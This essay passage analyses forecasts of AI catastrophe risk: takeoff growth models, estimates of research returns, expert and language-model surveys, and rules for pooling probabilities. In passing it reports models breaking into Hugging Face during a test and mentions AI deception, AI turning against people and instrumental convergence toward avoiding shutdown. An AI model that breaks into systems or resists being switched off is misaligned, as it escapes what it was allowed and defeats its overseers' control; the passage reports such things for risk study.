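
These calculations assume that the forecaster knows ε. Suppose instead that beliefs about ε have a probability density π which is positive at zero, so values just above zero are plausible. The wait T* = 1/(εg) exceeds t only if ε lies between 0 and 1/(gt). For large t this interval is narrow, so its probability is about π(0)/(gt). Given that a blow-up occurs at all,

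P(wait > t | ε > 0) ≈ π(0) / (g · P(ε > 0) · t).

This is a fat tail with an index of 1, so the mean wait is infinite. Li and colleagues prove that the same formula holds when improvements also arrive at random. The mean is infinite because it averages 1/ε over values of ε that can be arbitrarily close to zero. Cases where takeoff never happens don't contribute, because the calculation excludes them.

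For illustration, they gave r a log-normal distribution matching an interval that Chan and colleagues cite, which puts 90% of the probability between 0.727 and 2.094. With this prior, r exceeds 1 with probability 0.743. If it does, the median wait under the smooth equation is 17.3 months, close to the wait at the central estimate, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. Chance alone gave a 0.014% probability of waiting more than five years, so uncertainty about r raises that probability about a thousandfold. The same prior gives about a one-in-three chance that the wait is less than a year, which the smooth equation rules out at the central estimate.

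### Which way the tail points

The waiting time has a fat tail towards late dates. Its median is under a year and a half, so its infinite mean does not imply that takeoff is far off.

The distribution of capability at a fixed date has a fat upper tail. After twelve months, software has improved about 6-fold if ε is 0, 8-fold if it is 0.1 and 26-fold if it is 0.39. If ε is above 0.54, which has a probability of about 25% under Li and colleagues' prior, the improvement is infinite by then. This tail is heavier than any power law, because the chance of exceeding any given level is at least about 25%. Chance alone can also produce a fat tail, even when ε is known. If each improvement is a doubling and ε is 0.39, capability has a 14% chance of becoming infinite within a year, so its average at that date is infinite.

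The chance of catastrophe depends on how likely AI is to pass a dangerous level of capability by a given date, and on how much more dangerous it is beyond that level. Catastrophe is therefore not certain even if the average capability is infinite.

### Testing the infinite wait

The 1/t tail applies only to the date when software becomes infinite. For any ε of zero or more, the smooth equation produces an X-fold improvement within (ln X)/g, which is 45 months for a thousandfold improvement. If software had still not become infinite after ten years, it would already have improved more than a hundred-millionfold. So if AI becomes dangerous at some finite level of capability, the time until it reaches that level has no fat tail in this model, unless the starting growth rate g might be close to zero.

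The tail also depends on beliefs about ε very close to zero. If a forecaster rules out values between 0 and 0.05, the smooth equation gives a wait of at most about 11 years, and the model with randomly timed improvements gives an exponential tail. If the forecaster's density instead falls to zero in proportion to ε, the tail index is 2 and the mean wait is finite. Either choice is difficult to justify with data. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement, knows their initial rate and wants to distinguish accelerating from steady growth with a 5% error rate. When ε is small, the number of improvements the observer needs to see grows as ε^(−2/3). If each improvement is a doubling and ε is 0.01, their formula gives about 88 improvements, by which time software would have improved by a factor of about 10²⁶.

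An improvement helps with research only after someone has trained and deployed the new system. Li and colleagues show that if this always takes a fixed time D, however short, there is no blow-up, and software remains finite at every date. When r is above 1, software still grows faster than exponentially. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would become a hundredfold in about six months and ten-thousandfold in about thirteen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) similarly concludes that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time to go once around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

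Moving some of the AI workforce from capabilities to safety has a weaker effect. Diverting a constant half of the workforce multiplies the wait by 2^1.4, from 17 months to 44. To prevent the blow-up, the diverted share has to rise with capability, to 47% when software is ten times as good as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as good. Even a rising share doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps pace, and Li and colleagues give an example in which the share approaches 100% but oversight still falls ever further behind capability.

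Physical limits must also end the acceleration eventually. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted in October 2026 that the population was still finite. A blow-up date can indicate that growth has been accelerating, but the model stops applying well before that date.

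### Where the estimates of r come from

Much depends on whether r is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a piece for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of papers, a proxy for research effort. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the wide range of estimates included values below 1.

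They also tried a more direct measure of effort, using OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power (compute) since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. With compute weighted at about two thirds, total research input grew by about 1.15 a year, so r was about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

Language models use ideas from computer vision and from universities, so neither measure covers all the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill think the missing research probably grew more slowly than research inside the companies, in which case the true r would be higher. They also had to assume that software efficiency improved at a constant rate. The model itself may be wrong for this use, because economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, not by orders of magnitude.

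Compute is a larger problem because past progress came from adding both researchers and compute, while in a software-driven takeoff the AI workforce grows but compute for experiments may not. If compute accounts for two thirds of research output and labour for one third, Ho and Whitfill conclude that r should be divided by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. If nothing can replace experiments, the feedback fails whatever the value of r.

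Dividing r by three throughout Li and colleagues' illustrative prior lowers the probability of takeoff from 74% to about 0.3%. Someone who gives the correction an even chance of being right would put the probability at about 37%, mostly because of doubt about which model to use. Widening the distribution for r within either model would not represent that doubt properly.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defends the feedback argument. It accepts that compute and training time will slow progress, but points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same compute can support more experiments as software improves. Nobody knows whether these gains are enough to keep r above 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they achieve, which would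 be much better evidence than another statistical analysis of the same papers.

Later work has not moved r clearly away from 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates making AI cheaper to run from making it more capable, and models an explosion as requiring both to improve fast enough. At its baseline estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% rules out an explosion, however fast capability improves. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, and uncertainty about growth in research input accounts for another 11%. With a baseline this close to the threshold, a prior that excludes values near it is hard to defend. By contrast, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times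 stronger to sustain itself.

There is now direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. METR's estimate supports the first step of the feedback argument, but it doesn't show that r is above 1, because handing research tasks to AI can speed up progress for a time at any value of r.

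### Simulating a software explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant, and r falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling, so software can't improve without limit. The simulations draw four inputs at random.

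| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns parameter r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research speed per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden derive their median for r from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double this to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the initial training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware, and finally to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen before full automation arrives. The range runs from a third of the median to three times the median.

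They differ most from Ho and Whitfill in the step from 4 to 3, where Ho and Whitfill's compute argument would instead divide r by three. Using that correction and keeping the other steps lowers the median to about 0.5. If the ratio between the top and bottom of the range stays the same, the chance that r exceeds 1 falls from about 58% to about 21%.

Davidson and Houlden express their results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of that progress to software, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. The table compares their results with a simple calculation in which the initial speed-up stays constant and feedback has no effect.

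| Progress compressed | Probability in the simulations | Probability from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback barely changes the probabilities over a full year, presumably because it speeds progress up in some simulations and lets it slow down in others. But it doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, and accounts for the whole 12% chance of ten years' progress in that time. The moderate results therefore depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden take this from surveys of researchers and rough calculations, and the estimates range from 5 to 417 depending on the method. The extreme results depend on r and the ceiling.

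Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach. That last limit follows from an input that caps software improvement at 16 years' worth of progress, so no simulation can fit 30 years of progress into one year. They say that their estimate of the ceiling involves a fair amount of guesswork, and that their model underestimates the tails in both directions. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on LessWrong, one of them agreed that it was fair to call the true uncertainty about the ceiling far wider than the simulated range. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

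Their results don't independently confirm Chan and colleagues' model either, because Davidson co-authored both papers and both use the same kind of growth equation.

### Evidence from the world economy

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE or earlier. Roodman wanted to test the common expectation that growth this century will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Extrapolating the long-run acceleration instead gives a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043, according to a colleague's review, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's less technical account, interpreted the work as giving a 50% chance of infinite output before 2047.

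Roodman concludes from the fit that the world economy is unstable over the long term, not that growth is destined to rise. If the model also tracks natural resources, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into a collapse.

The main difficulty is that growth hasn't accelerated recently. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. The review offers an explanation based on the same feedback loop as the AI models. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. Advanced AI could restore it if output can buy more AI researchers. On this view, the historical data show what happens when the loop operates, but not when or whether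 AI will restore it.

Economists' own forecasts of long-run growth also vary, though far less than this. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined a survey of experts with a statistical analysis. Their median for growth in world output per person between 2010 and 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Over 90 years, growth one standard deviation below the median multiplies output per person by about 2.4, while growth one standard deviation above it multiplies output by about 17, a sevenfold difference. But average growth of 30% a year would be about 25 standard deviations above the median. If the forecast were a normal distribution, the probability of explosive growth would be practically zero, so a forecaster who gave Roodman's model even a 1% weight would get nearly all their probability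 of explosive growth from that model.

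## Surveys and panels: what experts say and how far apart they are

Someone who knew exactly how fast AI will improve would still have to judge how likely fast progress is to kill people, because growth models don't estimate that probability. Surveys collect experts' estimates of it directly. Across surveys, the estimates for global catastrophe by 2100 range from a few per cent to above 10%, and individual experts differ far more.

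### Surveys from 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments. An event counted as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

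The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 12%, and of human extinction caused by AI at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. For catastrophe from all causes together, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. The two groups therefore differed by a factor of about six on AI catastrophe but only about two on catastrophe in general.

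In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents answered 5% or more. The question also covers futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control, so the 5% isn't comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction.

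*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

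Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so deep that for a million years either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The estimates differ by a factor of about 170, or by 5.3 on the log-odds scale, which is more than the distance between 1% and 50%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap is little evidence of how common such disagreements are, but it does show that they can persist through two months of argument.

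### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, and a separate group of superforecasters. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of catastrophe under slow AI progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, published on insider.gr, gives the answers that assume neither scenario.

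| AI-caused catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, no scenario | Median expert, rapid progress | Median superforecaster, no scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely by 2030 as slow progress does, and about 5 times as likely by 2100. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

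The median for 2100 among LEAP's superforecasters is close to the tournament's 2.1%, while the median among its experts is less than half the tournament's 12%. The tournament recruited specialists in existential risk, whereas LEAP recruits prominent scientists, economists and policy researchers whom governments would be likely to consult. This change in who counts as an expert could explain the whole difference between the expert medians, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

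It is also unclear which disasters would count as "directly caused" by AI. Respondents' scenarios included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear war that AI helps to escalate, and AI that turns against people. One respondent wrote that the most plausible routes to so many deaths would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Whether a nuclear war that AI helped to escalate counts depends on how the forecaster assigns causes. The median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a low share treated the other dangers as separate.

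### A lower threshold and much higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures for a much nearer date. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

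On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. These estimates are all conditional on governments and organisations adding no new AI-specific safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

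The catastrophic level included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms worldwide. A cyberattack could therefore qualify through financial losses alone. LEAP's death threshold is about 800 times higher. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because estimates already put some current damage above that level. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of around 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

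The definition may not explain the whole difference. LEAP's experts put a 62% chance on their smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) happening by 2050, and a one-in-four chance on it coming by 2031 if it happens at all. Together, these imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel's estimate is higher, at 21.5%, even though it covers a single risk and sets a much larger minimum number of deaths. Its definition also includes political and social harms, and its figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. But the Delphi experts may also be more worried, since they specialise in AI risk and rated only the risks they knew best.

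The 24 figures can't be added to get the probability that at least one of the risks occurs. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, that probability would be 85%. If the same few scenarios caused all the risks, it could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated and did not ask for the joint probability.

The 95% confidence interval for the experts' average estimate for dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%. It comes from repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so it estimates how much the average would change with a different group of similar experts. A large enough panel would make the interval very narrow even if everyone on it were wrong.

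### Asking language models

The Forecasting Research Institute also puts these questions to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project with AI forecasters that Harford wrote about. On 10 September 2026, AIRO used four language models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

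For 2050 the models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, so if the median is 6%, the three models other than Opus 5 must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. The agreement among those three is weak evidence, because two companies made all four models, which probably learned from much of the same text. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model also searches the web before it answers, so it could find the published surveys and base its estimate on them.

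The models' 6% is three times the median LEAP expert's 2% and close to the experts' 5% for rapid progress. The models' forecast may reflect a high probability of rapid progress. It also came three months after the experts' forecasts and followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Estimates can also change quickly. In October, Harford quoted an AIRO estimate of less than 5% by 2050, at least one percentage point lower than in September.

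### Surveys that produce no probability

Some recent surveys record concern without measuring a probability. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, asking whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

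"Very plausible" might mean 5% to one researcher and 60% to another, and "major risk" has no threshold. In the same poll, 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity, and 29% expected a bad one. Many respondents may think AI will be good on balance but still carries a serious risk.

A survey of American national security practitioners has a similar limitation. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept to keep American leadership in AI. Someone who would accept 0.1% and someone who would accept 20% can both be in that majority. The result shows whether respondents find the risk tolerable, which matters for policy, but it can't be converted into a probability.

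### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

A wide spread of forecasts can arise because each expert is unsure or because confident experts contradict one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated these two causes in LEAP's first three waves, which had 339 expert participants. For many questions about quantities, each expert gave a 25%, 50% and 75% quantile. The team fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and averaged the distributions. If expert i's distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the variance of the combined distribution is

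total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The average of σᵢ² measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the variance of the μᵢ measures disagreement between them. Across all questions of this kind, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. If all the experts adopted the same central estimate but remained just as unsure, about half of the variance would remain.

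On one question, the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Experts' own uncertainty contributed 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030, so disagreement between experts accounted for a larger share at the later date. This split also depends on the fitted curves, because three quantiles don't show what an expert believes about outcomes beyond them. An expert who gave extreme outcomes a fat tail could report the same three quantiles as one who did not.

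The equal split does not carry over to catastrophe. A probability for a yes-or-no event has no separate spread, but the same formula still applies. If expert i gives probability pᵢ and the average is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

Suppose everyone in one of the adversarial collaboration's two groups gave exactly 20%, and everyone in the other gave exactly 0.12%. Disagreement would then make up only 11% of the total variance, although the groups differ by a factor of 170. For an unlikely event, most of the variance comes from not knowing whether the event will happen, and that remains even if everyone agrees on the probability. Log-odds better show how far apart experts are on rare catastrophes.

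Experts in the Delphi study broadly agreed that the typical harm from AI would be "substantial", the middle of five levels, but differed sharply over the probability of the catastrophic level. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI that pursues unintended goals, than about risks like cybercrime. A survey limited to the most likely outcome would not reveal such disagreement about the tail.

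### Familiarity with the arguments

Experts may disagree partly because some have never encountered the arguments for worrying. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

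The correlation may arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them. People who find the arguments weak may also stop reading early, which would make their unfamiliarity partly a result of their scepticism.

The adversarial collaboration helps test Field's explanation, because its sceptics did study the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, and the sceptics still put the risk at 0.12%, so familiarity alone evidently doesn't close the gap. Most of them were superforecasters, though, and Field's explanation could still be right for AI researchers who have never considered the question. It is also unclear whether the sceptics' arguments changed the other side's estimates. Of six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three attributed this to policymakers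 and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

### Who answers

Most people invited to take these surveys don't complete them. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% took part. The Delphi team could track 826 of its invitations, and 20% of those led to a completed survey. Of the 4,013 people on LEAP's main sampling lists, 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey by the end of the third wave. The rate for industry professionals was 3.5%.

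A low response rate can bias a survey if people's views affect whether they answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read AI Impacts' questions and declined because he thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the published median is too high. Saeri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own study, which let people nominate themselves.

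Without assumptions about nonrespondents, the data tell us very little about the views of all the researchers AI Impacts invited. Of those invited, 14% responded, and half of the respondents gave 5% or more. The share of all invited researchers who would give 5% or more could therefore be anywhere from 7%, if no nonrespondents would, to 93%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but deciding how much to narrow the range takes judgement.

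In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for differences between the people they invited and those who responded. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, under a deliberately broad definition that counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or who has had funding from the movement. Staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Weighting the respondents to match the original list on these and other characteristics, such as age and continent, hardly changed the headline results.

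This is reassuring about the questions in the first three waves, which covered subjects such as electricity use and working hours, but less so about catastrophe, where ties to effective altruism are likely to matter more. Weighting also can't correct for differences the team did not measure. For example, if the lab employees who had time for a monthly survey were less worried than their colleagues, giving their answers more weight would not correct that bias.

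### What the question asks

Asking researchers an open question gives a different picture from asking them for a probability. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worries them most about AI, and sorted the answers by hand. Only 3% prioritized existential risk, so Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that "our survey suggests not".

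This is consistent with the AI Impacts results. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. When people name their greatest worry, they weigh how likely something is, how bad it would be and how much attention it is getting. The Delphi study shows the same effect among its participants. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th of the 24 risks when they chose their top three concerns, but only 20th when the specialists rated severity.

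Small differences in wording can also change what a number means. LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The original paper presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected, and comments under *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute changed the wording. The new wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

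People with very different beliefs could answer 23%. One might be sure that progress will be moderate, and so give rapid progress no chance, but expect the panel to be divided. Another might see a 23% chance that the whole panel will agree on rapid progress.

The distinction matters for catastrophe because the experts' risk estimates depend heavily on the scenario. Suppose rapid progress has a 23% chance and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100. It would contribute 2.3 percentage points, nearly half of the median expert's overall 5%. With a 60% chance, it would contribute 6 points, more than the entire 5%. (Medians don't combine exactly this way, so this is only a rough check.) The disputed question is therefore an unreliable source for the probability of rapid progress, one of the most important inputs to the overall risk.

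### The severity curve behind the answers

LEAP's two thresholds allow a rough estimate of how quickly its experts think the probability falls as the death toll rises. A single power law needed a tail index of about 0.15 to fit their answers for rapid progress and 0.25 for slow progress. With no scenario assumed, the medians for 2050 are 62% for the smaller event and 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity. Treating both thresholds as numbers of deaths gives

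α = ln(62/2) / ln(800,000,000/50) ≈ 0.21.

This is an illustration, not a finding of the Forecasting Research Institute. The index is 0.26 for superforecasters, whose medians are 70% and 0.88%.

| Deaths of at least | Probability by 2050 on the experts' curve |
|---|---|
| 50 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 million | 8% |
| 800 million | 2% |
| everyone | 1.2% |

The curve falls slowly. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by only 38%, so more than half of all catastrophes that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone. The tournament participants' median forecasts for 2100 implied a steeper drop. Experts put AI-caused extinction at a quarter the probability of AI-caused catastrophe, and superforecasters put it at less than a fifth. Over that last tenfold step, these ratios correspond to power-law indices of about 0.6 and 0.74. The two sets of answers came from different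 people in different years, but a curve that gets steeper at the highest death tolls fits both better than a single power law.

The mixed threshold makes the estimated tail too thin, because it also counts costly events that kill almost no one. If only half of the 62% belonged to events with 50 deaths, the starting point would be 31% and the index would drop to 0.17, which means an even fatter tail.

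The use of separate medians is harder to correct for. The expert with the median answer for small events may not be the one with the median answer for large events, so the curve may not describe any one person's beliefs. Suppose a third of the panel gives 90% for the small event and 0.1% for the large one, another third gives 62% and 10%, and the rest give 40% and 2%. The medians are 62% and 2%, as in the survey, but the three groups' indices are 0.41, 0.11 and 0.18. With an index of 0.41, the chance that an event with 50 deaths grows into one with 800 million is about 1 in 900, and with 0.11 it is about 1 in 6. Distinguishing such a panel from one whose members all share the same curve would require each expert's pair of answers.

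## Rules for combining expert probabilities

The same five expert answers can yield a combined estimate of 15%, 5%, 4% or less than 1%, depending on the rule used to combine them. The choice matters little when experts roughly agree, but their estimates of AI catastrophe risk often differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Four rules and one panel

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. A linear pool is their weighted mean,

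p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add to 1. With equal weights the mean is 15.2%. The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of those 15.2 points, and the three lowest answers together contribute 1.2.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. It would still be 5% if the two highest answers were 6% and 7%, or if both were 90%.

A logarithmic pool averages the experts' log-odds. For a yes-or-no event and equal weights, this is the geometric mean of their odds:

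p/(1−p) = [p₁/(1−p₁) × … × pₙ/(1−pₙ)]^(1/n).

The five log-odds are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and 0. Their average is −3.17, which corresponds to 4.0%.

Extremizing moves a combined probability further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor a, which turns p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ).

With a = 1.5, the log-odds fall from −3.17 to −4.75 and the estimate from 4.0% to 0.9%.

A sixth expert who is almost certain that nothing will happen affects these rules very differently.

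| Rule | Five experts | Sixth says one in a million | Sixth says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

Lowering one expert's estimate from one in a million to one in a billion hardly changes the mean or the median, but it cuts the logarithmic pool's estimate by a further factor of three.

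An expert who answers 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so the logarithmic pool is 0% whatever the other experts answer. If Jensen Huang and Evan Hubinger had answered the same question, pooling Huang's "0% chance" with Hubinger's 10% would have given 0%. For this reason, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) defines the logarithmic pool only for experts who rule nothing out.

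Researchers who want a logarithmic pool of a large survey must delete or replace any answers of 0%. Suppose a tenth of the respondents answer 0% and the logarithmic pool of the rest is 5%. Replacing each zero with 0.1% gives a combined estimate of 3.4%, while using one in a billion gives 0.9%.

### How much an extreme answer should count

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the mean. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, the correct estimate is the average of their probabilities. The same reasoning applies to a single forecaster who is unsure which model is right. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety commented on AI risk, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", and suggested taking a geometric average, which would give about 2%. If the forecaster thinks each figure is equally likely to come from the right model, the estimate should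 be 10.1%.

The post also argues that one unreliable person can move an average of log-odds without limit. A reader replied with a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket an excellent buy, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader then imagined the same ten estimates for the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the sequence's length, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the outlier is right, but the two cases can't be told apart from the estimates alone.

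The rules also differ in how far an expert can move the result by exaggerating. In the five-person panel, an expert who believes 5% but answers 100% raises the mean from 15.2% to 34.2%, while one who answers 0% lowers it only to 14.2%. The mean is much easier to push up than down when the event is unlikely. In a logarithmic pool, a dishonest expert can push the result as far as they like in either direction. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that logarithmic pools cannot meet one formal standard of resistance to manipulation, and cites work by Dietrich and List that derives the linear pool from a different standard.

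### Merging outcomes and sharing evidence

Surveys often divide AI catastrophe into types, such as misuse by people and loss of control over AI. Suppose one expert gives misuse 9% and loss of control 1%, another gives them 1% and 9%, and both give 90% to no catastrophe. They agree that the total risk is 10%. The linear pool gives 5% for each type, which keeps the total at 10%. The logarithmic pool takes geometric means of 3%, 3% and 90%, and rescales them to add to 100%. This lowers the total risk to 6.25% because the experts disagreed about how the catastrophe would happen.

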